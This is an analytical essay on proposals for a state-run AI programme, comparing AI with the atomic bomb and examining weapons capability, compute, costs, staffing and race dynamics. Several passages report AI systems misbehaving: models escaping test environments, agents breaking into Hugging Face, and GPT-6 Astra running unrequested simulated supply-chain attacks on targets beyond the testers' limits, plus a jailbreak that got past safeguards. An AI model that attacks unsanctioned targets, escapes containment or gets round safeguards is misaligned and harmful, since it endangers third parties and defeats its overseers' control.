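AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises an argument from Foreign Affairs that recent AI escapes from test environments are unlikely to sustain political pressure for long-term oversight, because they caused no large-scale harm and are remote from most people's lives. This may be one reason the July attack led only to a voluntary accord.

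Hatz defends the nuclear comparison despite these differences. She finds that researchers use it to borrow concepts, to learn which policies would fail for AI, and to make ambitious proposals respectable, and that none of these uses requires AI to resemble a bomb closely. Her defence works for scholars comparing the two cases, but it does not support the argument that the state should build AI because it built the bomb. That argument holds only if AI shares the features that made state construction of the bomb necessary.

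### AI as a weapon in 2026

AI has nevertheless become more weapon-like since Aschenbrenner wrote, most clearly in hacking. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety rules. Under the 2025 version of those rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal. Two days later OpenAI began offering selected customers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers gets the full capability.

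OpenAI was judging its own product, so independent tests matter more. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended organisations.

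In September the institute reported on a pre-release version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, corrupting software that other organisations rely on. The attacks were simulated, but nobody had asked for them, and the targets were outside the limits that the testers had set. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The increase shows how fast the capability is growing. The attacks also show a serious defect in Astra as a weapon, since an army has little use for one that chooses its own targets. The finding supports tight control of such models more strongly than it supports giving them to the military.

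The Breakthrough Journal argues that there is less cause for alarm. It points out that every high-profile incident has come from tests designed to push models to their limits, that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its standard safeguards in the Hugging Face case, and that commercially released models with reasonable safeguards have given no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment. These points are reassuring about commercial products, but they matter less to the argument that AI is a weapon. A military user would want the safeguards off, and a thief with a copy of the weights would try to remove them, so the relevant measure is what the model can do without them.

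The evidence on biological weapons is weaker and harder to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

The best experiment points to a smaller effect, though it tested different people with older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet. About four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the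 trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the other group, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The two findings are compatible. Mid-2025 models did little to help novices finish difficult laboratory work, and a 2026 model may well help experts who already have money, equipment and training. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so the old result does not show that newer models would help novices as little. If AI mainly benefits well-resourced groups, it mostly strengthens states that could already run a weapons programme. That would be a serious problem, but it would not make AI a new weapon of mass destruction that anyone with the weights could use.

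Cyber capability is also hard to separate into weapon and tool. Anthropic has said that it did not specifically train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. These improvements also make the model better at repairing the flaws it finds, so a government that took control of it as a weapon would also be taking control of the country's best coding tool. With uranium, the difference can be measured. Most nuclear power stations use uranium containing 3 to 5 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while bombs normally use about 90 percent, so an inspector can tell how close a stockpile is to being usable in a weapon. There is no similar measure that separates an excellent programmer from an excellent hacker.

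### Power through diffusion

Some writers think the weapon argument misunderstands how technology makes countries powerful. General-purpose technologies spread through the whole economy, and their users keep improving them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the advantage from such technologies goes to the country that spreads them most widely, which depends on having large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt them. Many strategists assume instead that a country rises by inventing a new technology first and dominating the industry that makes it.

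In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing, helped by a broad system of engineering education. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan's lead in memory chips and consumer electronics would let it overtake them. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because the United States spread computing through more of its economy.

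A general-purpose technology takes a long time to spread. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw the main gains in productivity only in the 1920s. Early adopters replaced the steam engine that drove a whole factory with one large electric motor. The big improvement came when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building around the work. If AI follows this pattern, a secret programme would concentrate scarce talent on the invention and neglect the adaptation that produces most of the benefit. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggests that the contest with China may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on who puts AI to work.

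Military power might be an exception, since armies do not need to wait for an economy to reorganise. Ding and Allan Dafoe addressed this objection in *Engines of Power* (2023). They found that electricity changed armed forces gradually over a long period, through many separate innovations, and that the process depended on a country's wider industry. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes two views of how AI itself could affect military power. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that it could favour early movers and states able to use it on a large scale. RAND, the American research organisation, suggested in a 2026 assessment that cheap AI-guided drones may favour industrial powers able to produce them in great numbers, though it expects sophisticated weapons to keep a role. On either view, the country with the best model would still need factories and a competent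 army to benefit.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but that the change will take decades. A model may do well on a test long before it is reliable enough for a hospital, and hospitals then have good reasons to adopt new tools slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because these concentrate power and fail badly when the technology gets out anyway. They would rather make society harder to damage, for example by strengthening its defences against attackers. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. Opponents of the programme often cite the essay without mentioning this exclusion.

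The events of 2026 fit poorly with both accounts. Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with benefits, which come slowly because millions of people have to change how they work. An attacker does not have to wait for that. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a single company's test and used capabilities that the public did not have. Slow diffusion therefore gives little protection against sabotage or theft by whoever has the best model. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders. That may still prove right, but with Mythos the defenders' advantage depended on Anthropic first sharing the model with trusted organisations so they could repair their systems. An open release would have given attackers the tool at the same time as defenders.

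Better test scores do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks and might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. The remaining disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is probably far off, while he expects it within a few years. Both sides of the paper also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one, whereas a secret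 state programme of the kind Aschenbrenner wants would be trying to bring one about.

Advocates could also accept that AI is a general-purpose technology and still want a state programme. The American military paid for much of the early development of computers, which are as general-purpose as any technology in history. So AI being general-purpose does not settle who should develop it first, though it does mean that more would be lost by keeping it from everyone else.

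### Whether civilian uses could wait

Aschenbrenner answers that security should come first and civilian products later, as Boeing's bombers came before the 707 airliner. In Situational Awareness he also cites the private nuclear power industry, which flourished in the 1960s and 1970s after the government had built the bomb.

Civilian nuclear power did have to wait until after the bomb. In 1946 Congress put reactors as well as bomb material under state ownership, and private companies could not own a reactor until 1954. The first full-scale American civilian station began producing electricity in December 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. But nobody had to give up a nuclear power station during those years, because none existed. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people already use AI, and companies have built products and working habits around it.

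Civilian and military aviation developed side by side and borrowed from each other. Boeing paid for the 707's prototype itself, intending to sell one version to the Air Force as a tanker and another to airlines, and flew it in July 1954. The British Comet had begun carrying paying passengers by jet in May 1952. This precedent supports buying military AI from companies that also sell to the public, rather than first taking the technology away from the public.

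The car industry is a closer precedent for taking a product away from the public. American factories stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and did not resume until 1945. Drivers put up with it because the country was fighting a world war and because they could keep the cars they had. The programme could similarly leave existing AI models on sale and withhold only new ones, which would be much easier to defend than a general ban. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI came close to this for a few weeks.

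The case for a longer wait depends partly on whether companies can remove the dangerous abilities from the models they sell. If Astra reliably refuses dangerous requests, the public can have the coding assistant now while a small group of testers keeps the full version. The jailbreak that prompted the June ban suggests that refusals do not always work. But a flaw in the safeguards justifies withholding a model only until someone fixes it, and a ban on civilian use for several years would need evidence that nobody can fix it.

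Waiting would also achieve little if people could get nearly the same thing elsewhere. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that open-weight models, which anyone may download and which trail the best closed ones, will be good enough for most businesses, most criminals and many core military tasks. If so, the programme would deprive Americans of the best civilian tools while keeping dangerous ones from few enemies. The case for waiting is stronger if the newest models can do something terrible that slightly older ones cannot, and if the gap lasts long enough to prepare for it. Cyber capability in 2026 partly fits that description, and a delay of months would have given defenders enough time to repair their systems.

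Aschenbrenner would wait longer, until "the initial peril has passed", but he gives no criterion for this, and it would be hard to write one without an event like the Trinity nuclear test. Officials would have to decide for themselves that they no longer needed their monopoly. By contrast, the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb when Congress opened reactors to private owners in 1954.

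## Money, chips and staff

Holding back civilian uses would be easier to justify if the programme could reach superintelligence sooner than the companies will. In 1942 no company was competing with the Army to build an atomic bomb, because the government was the only possible customer and nobody knew whether it would work. In 2026 four American companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending, most of it on data centres and the chips inside them. A state programme would have to build faster than these companies.

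### Private spending and the wartime budget

That figure dates from the companies' first-quarter results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as of the end of October, at between $720 billion and $740 billion. That is about 2.3 percent of US GDP, which is a little over $31 trillion, and nearly six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. NASA's peak budget in the Apollo years was a larger share than the Manhattan Project's, at about 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion today, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) gives Apollo only 0.4 percent, perhaps because it leaves out NASA's other work.

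These percentages overstate American AI investment. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, all four companies also build abroad, and much of the new capacity will run services for customers. But even if only a third of the money counted, it would match NASA's peak share. The government's own effort is much smaller. According to Townhall, AI developers have committed $2.4 billion of compute to the Genesis Mission, about a third of one percent of what the four companies are spending.

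But private money can run out. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that four tech giants lost about $900 billion in market value in a day after the results came out. Google's parent company plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. If investors lost patience, the state might be the only funder left at this scale. That is a decent argument for public money, but Washington could supply it through loans or guaranteed purchases without merging the companies or making their work secret.

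### How large a run the state could train

In July 2025 Berg and Ho, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations (FLOP) by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run when they wrote and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4. In the project they imagine, the government pools the private sector's AI compute and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at their peaks. They leave open how secret the project would be and how much of it the companies would run, so their estimate reflects only the pooled compute and the spending.

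They reach the headline figure in two ways. In the first, they start from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, and assume that chips do 30 percent more work per dollar each year. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the chips bought with this budget would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In the second, they start from Nvidia's sales. If American purchases keep growing on trend, the country will have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The headline figure lies between the two results.

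Berg and Ho estimate that running all those chips on one site would take 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. They think the government could manage it, because utilities and developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and Washington could give the project priority. But their power estimate looks too low. They seem to have cut the chips' electricity use to 40 percent to match the 40 percent working speed, though a chip draws much more than 40 percent of its maximum power during a training run. The project could need nearly twice as much power as they estimate, which would exceed all of that new gas capacity.

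Two of Berg and Ho's assumptions are also out of date. They expected the project to spend for three years, but as of December 2026 it has not begun, so it could meet the 2027 date only by taking over chips that companies have already bought. They also imagined the whole national effort spending $244 billion a year, and the four companies' capital spending is now about three times that. A NASA-sized budget would add perhaps a third to the companies' spending, and some of the extra money would only bid up the price of the same chips. The project could still help by pooling the country's compute under one organisation, which Berg and Ho estimate would, with no other help, bring the largest runs forward by about a year.

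### Eight months, once

A simple example with round numbers helps show where such a gain comes from. The arithmetic in the rest of this section is this reference's own, not a published estimate. Suppose that three developers have equal compute and that each one's training compute grows fivefold a year. If they merge, the new organisation has three times the compute each had before. A single developer would have reached that level alone after *t* years, where 5ᵗ = 3, so *t* = ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months.

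The merged project gains those eight months only once. Afterwards its compute grows at the old rate, unless it can also buy chips faster than its members could. Berg and Ho estimate a gain of a year because they consider a bigger merger, which they expect to multiply the largest project's compute by four or five when compute is growing about fourfold a year. Whether gaining a few months would matter depends on how close the rivals are and what the leader does with the time.

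Real developers have unequal amounts of compute. If the leader has half of the total, a merger only doubles its compute and gains about five months. In 2024 Epoch AI assumed that a single company could gather between 10 and 40 percent of the available supply. A project that took all of it would have between 2.5 and 10 times as much compute as the leader and gain roughly seven to seventeen months. But it would have to take the chips from every other user in the country, including those running hospital software.

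Pooled chips would not work as one big machine. Anthropic alone uses four kinds, made by or for Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and engineers must rewrite a good deal of training software to move it from one kind to another. It is also hard to keep a single training run synchronised across distant sites. The pooled compute would be more useful for smaller experiments, which can run separately. Anthropic also rents most of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and several others. A programme that took over Anthropic would inherit rental agreements, and it would have to deal with the cloud companies to control the chips themselves.

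Power and chip supply could shrink the gain further. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald, so at least one of the four has more money than it can spend on capacity. Power plants of more than three gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Berg and Ho concede that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt a national project, could also cut off its hardware.

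Compute may not be the main limit. Before a very large run, developers test their methods at intermediate sizes, and each test has to finish before the next can begin. Berg and Ho suggest this may be part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. If good ideas are scarcer than chips, tripling the chips would gain less than eight months. A merger could also help with ideas, since each company presumably knows tricks that the others lack. Sharing those tricks might be worth more than sharing the hardware, though nobody outside the companies can say how much they are worth.

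### What customers pay for

Anthropic is the first stand-alone frontier company to sell shares to the public, so its finances are the easiest to check. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It took in another $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to the amended filing of 2 November, cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These figures are far more reliable than revenue figures leaked to the press, because a company that misstates its accounts to the regulator can face lawsuits and prosecution. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially, so it has no comparable public figure.

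Anthropic's IPO filing reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Most of this is an accounting charge for notes that investors can swap for shares, which became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss was only $693 million, so customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's work, including research. Compute cost 55 percent of revenue, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

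Anthropic's sales are about $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Tom's Hardware estimates that 66% of this is left after the cost of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. A programme that took over the company and stopped selling would therefore need about $45 billion a year from Congress just to keep its research at the present scale. It would need more for OpenAI and Google, and costs are rising. Anthropic has also signed purchase and lease commitments worth about $895 billion, almost entirely for computing, and must pay $69.8 billion of that over the next twelve months.

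The programme would gain little by turning customers away. In the first half of 2026, at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute already went to training, research and its own staff's use of its models, and at most 27 percent went to serving paying customers. Moving the customers' share to research would increase research compute by at most half. By the same arithmetic as before, that would be a one-time gain of about three months.

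A secret programme would also lose information from customers. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and when they complain or cancel, its engineers learn where the models fail. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, found the jailbreak that led to the June ban. A secret programme could still learn from its own engineers, who may be its most important users if the aim is to automate AI research. But they would be much less likely to discover faults that appear only in a bank or a law firm.

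If the programme left existing models on sale, it would keep most of the revenue at first. But customers pay for the best model they can get, and those who could switch would gradually move to whoever was still releasing new ones.

Buying the companies would cost far more than replacing their sales. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was worth $852 billion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026), and Anthropic announced a valuation of $965 billion in May. Both figures come from private funding rounds, in which a few investors agree on a price. Anthropic's share sale in November gave a better estimate of its value. It sold about 980 million shares at $83, which values the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has yet to issue. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, raising the larger figure above $2 trillion.

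CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the total raised as a record $81.3 billion, which agrees with the price and the number of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, cannot be used to confirm this total because the company left both figures blank. According to the prospectus, existing shareholders were also selling and the company would receive nothing from their sales, so Anthropic may have collected less than $81.3 billion.

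Even a market price is an uncertain measure of a company's value when only about 7 percent of the shares are on sale. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), investors cut their valuations of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. A government that had to pay full compensation would owe more than $1 trillion for this company alone, and the amount could change by half a trillion dollars during the legal dispute. A joint venture of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would avoid the purchase, but the companies would still want compensation for what they gave up.

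### Researchers and clearances

American security clearances normally go only to citizens. Non-citizens can get limited access in rare cases, but not to top-secret material. This matters in AI because many leading researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Many of those from abroad have since become citizens, so the share who are ineligible for a clearance is smaller than the share who came from abroad. But even citizens often wait more than half a year for a top-secret clearance, and investigators look closely at relatives abroad.

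The June export ban, which covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, was the closest thing to a trial run of a laboratory working without its foreign researchers. Fortune (2026) treated it as a warning to investors that the US government could switch off a company's main product overnight. The ban provides little evidence about how a laboratory would manage for a year without those researchers, because Anthropic turned the models off for everybody.

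The Manhattan Project got round the problem by bending its rules. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first reactor in December 1942. In July 1943 Groves ordered security officers to clear Oppenheimer despite their objections to his left-wing connections. A determined commander could do the same for AI researchers, but the project also employed Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team and gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Quick clearances would weaken the protection against spies that Aschenbrenner relies on, and thorough ones would use up months that the merger was supposed to save.

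Some researchers might also refuse. Many have already signed the letter asking the industry to slow down. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 because the company limited military use of its models, and the two sides are still in court. An open military crisis with China might bring in volunteers, as the fear of a German bomb did in 1942, but in peacetime the programme would probably have to pay people to accept the restrictions. It could do that through company contracts, which are not subject to federal pay limits.

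Government purchasing is also slow. In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for a single cloud-computing contract, JEDI. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. In December 2022 it gave the work to four companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. A frontier AI company would have gone through several generations of models in that time. Operation Warp Speed avoided such delays by using looser contracts and money that Congress had already approved, so an AGI programme could move faster if Congress were as alarmed about AGI as it was about Covid-19.

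### What the state could speed up

Advocates can fairly answer that the government has some tools no company has. A DX rating would speed up the programme's supplies, but in the first year or two much of the gain would come from making other American buyers wait. Over time, guaranteed orders might persuade manufacturers to build more factories, which would help everyone.

The government also has land and can speed up its own permits. Companies need little help constructing the buildings. According to Berg and Ho, Musk's xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when even sixteen months would have been impressive. Companies do need help with power plants and grid connections, which Chessen and Martell consider arguably a harder problem for the United States than chips. A federal project could build its own power plants on federal land. But in July 2025 the Energy Department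 offered four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, to private data-centre developers, so companies can get some of this help without a merger.

The programme could also end duplicated work. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train by the start of 2027, and a single project would not need 30. That figure overstates the waste, because it includes successive versions from the same company and models from developers outside America. Some of the duplication is also useful. Chessen and Martell argue that private investment already leans too heavily on one approach to AI, and they want public money to go to other approaches in case that one fails.

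Groves also funded several ways of enriching uranium, as well as plutonium production, because nobody knew which would work first. In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos discovered that their design for a plutonium bomb would not work. They could switch to a different design because a small group there had been working on it since 1943.

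## What a lead would be worth

Merging the American companies might gain them about eight months, and only once. A country eight months ahead might just have better software than its rivals, or it might be able to dictate to them. Hardly anyone would propose a crash programme just for better software, so the case for one depends on a lead being worth far more than that.

### What counts as decisive

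In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages that would let their holder "achieve complete world domination". The holder does not have to use them, but it must be able to impose its will on every other state, which no country has ever been able to do. The United States perhaps came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the Americans responded by flying in supplies.

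An ordinary military edge can still be overwhelming. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition led by the United States, with weapons he estimates were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of military research in a few years. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the same coalition could not have invaded the Soviet Union, which did.

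Aschenbrenner accepts that a decisive advantage would have to work against nuclear powers too. Besides the drone swarms meant to destroy missiles before launch, he expects better sensors to find submarines and better defences to shoot down whatever is left. But nuclear states have designed their forces to survive heavy losses, and an attacker that missed one submarine could lose its largest cities. Britain's missile submarines, for example, carry handwritten letters from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government no longer exists.

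*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a mathematical idealisation. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the more realistic case in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Aschenbrenner and most other writers use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for a rapid AI-driven rise in capabilities that need not meet either condition. An explosion in any of these senses could happen without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because two countries might go through it at the same time or the leader might lose control of its own systems.

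### The premises of the race

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four premises: AGI will soon be technically feasible; a state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage; a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other state is already racing to AGI, or probably will. They count a country as racing only if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before others do, so heavy spending on AI for the sake of the economy would not qualify.

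They accept the premise about feasibility for the sake of argument, but the premise matters. If AGI is 25 years away, a lead gained today will probably disappear long before it could decide anything.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly doubt that a lead would bring a decisive advantage. Advocates seem to imagine a level of capability that beats every level below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the gap may matter more, so that AI at level 30 would overwhelm a rival at level 15 but perhaps not one at level 29. Large gaps are hard to open because followers can copy the leader, sometimes by training their own models on the answers of the leader's model. A state that sees itself falling behind can also steal the leader's weights or attack its data centres.

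The best reply is that an intelligence explosion could carry the leader from level 15 to level 30 while the follower rose a level or two. The two philosophers answer that such rapid improvement would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, which would then give it no advantage. The leader therefore has good reason to be afraid, but this will not reassure the follower, who cannot count on the leader losing control.

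They grant that it matters who gets a decisive advantage, but they argue that most of the dangers would remain after someone won the race. Whoever controlled a perfectly obedient AGI could still misuse it. A frightened rival could start a war to stop it, society might break down under changes it could not absorb, and people might gradually hand over decisions until they no longer ran anything. Solving alignment would therefore remove only one of the five catastrophic risks on their list. An advocate can reply that a Chinese victory would carry the same dangers and a dictatorship as well, which is a strong reply to anyone who proposes letting China win. But racing makes the dangers worse for the winner too, since it leaves less time for laws, treaties and safety research. The United States should therefore also compare a hurried victory with a world in which neither side hurries.

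The remaining premise is that somebody else is racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. If they were right, an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win.

Aschenbrenner replies that mutual restraint would not last. Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so either side would have gained little by cheating. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, cheating could gain a side everything, and each side would expect the other to try. This argument holds only if a few months are decisive, but in that case a race is also at its most dangerous, because neither side can spare a month for safety.

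The two philosophers model the dispute as a game in which two countries each choose whether to race. The scores below show how a country ranks the possible outcomes, and only the order of the scores matters.

| Outcome for one country | Advocates of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

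On the advocates' scores, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. On the philosophers' scores, a country should race only if it expects its rival to, so two countries that trust each other can both hold back.

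On their own, the arguments about catastrophe only lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. That is still better than the 0 a country gets for holding back while the other races, so racing would remain the better choice. The game changes only if mutual restraint is better for a country than racing alone, which depends on how much a lone racer would really win and how much cooperation would achieve.

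It also matters whether a mutual race is better than letting a rival race alone, a question Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open. If human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, and a mutual race makes extinction likely enough, a country should hold back even if it is certain its rival will race. Someone who thinks, as Aschenbrenner does, that defeat could mean a permanent dictatorship will be much more willing to risk a race.

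Advocates offer two further reasons for speed. The first is that AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer. This supports developing AI quickly, but it is a poor reason for a secret programme that would keep the benefits from the public for years. The second is that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, and may eventually need their help with the research. The philosophers point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level before better ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour also achieve little if competition keeps developers from stopping when a model fails. Aschenbrenner's answer is to "cash in" part of the lead, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

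### The evidence for an explosion in 2026

AI systems are doing more AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" means level 4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work with no human involved. At level 4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, it does at least a large part of the task, under closer direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached level 5.

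Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they show who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If AI made half of a research project instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the project would finish only twice as fast. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where people now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up, which is compatible with the 26 percent.

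Outsiders have found Anthropic's judgements on this subject hard to check. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support its case. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample in a survey of model use and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. These criticisms concern an earlier report, so they do not show that the September finding is wrong. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own progress, saying it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

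Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI would have to help with research before progress accelerated by itself. They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. By their account, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. But good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

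The outcome depends on the balance between these effects. Suppose that algorithms improve by 1 percent while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. If new improvements then arrive more than 1 percent faster, progress accelerates without any outside help. If they arrive exactly 1 percent faster, progress continues at a constant exponential rate, and if the effect is smaller, growth slows down unless someone adds more people or chips. In symbols, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

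*a* + *bc* > 1

where *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the discovery of new ones, *b* is the effect of more capable AI on discovery, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. Each is the percentage change that a 1 percent change would cause. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors *a* is well below 1, so everything turns on how large *b* and *c* are for AI.

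To compare the condition with data, they measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They calculate that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the increase per point since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, so acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet, though the effect has recently been growing. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI engineers gain from the tools, and METR has found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. The true figure could be well below 9 percent or already near 15 percent.

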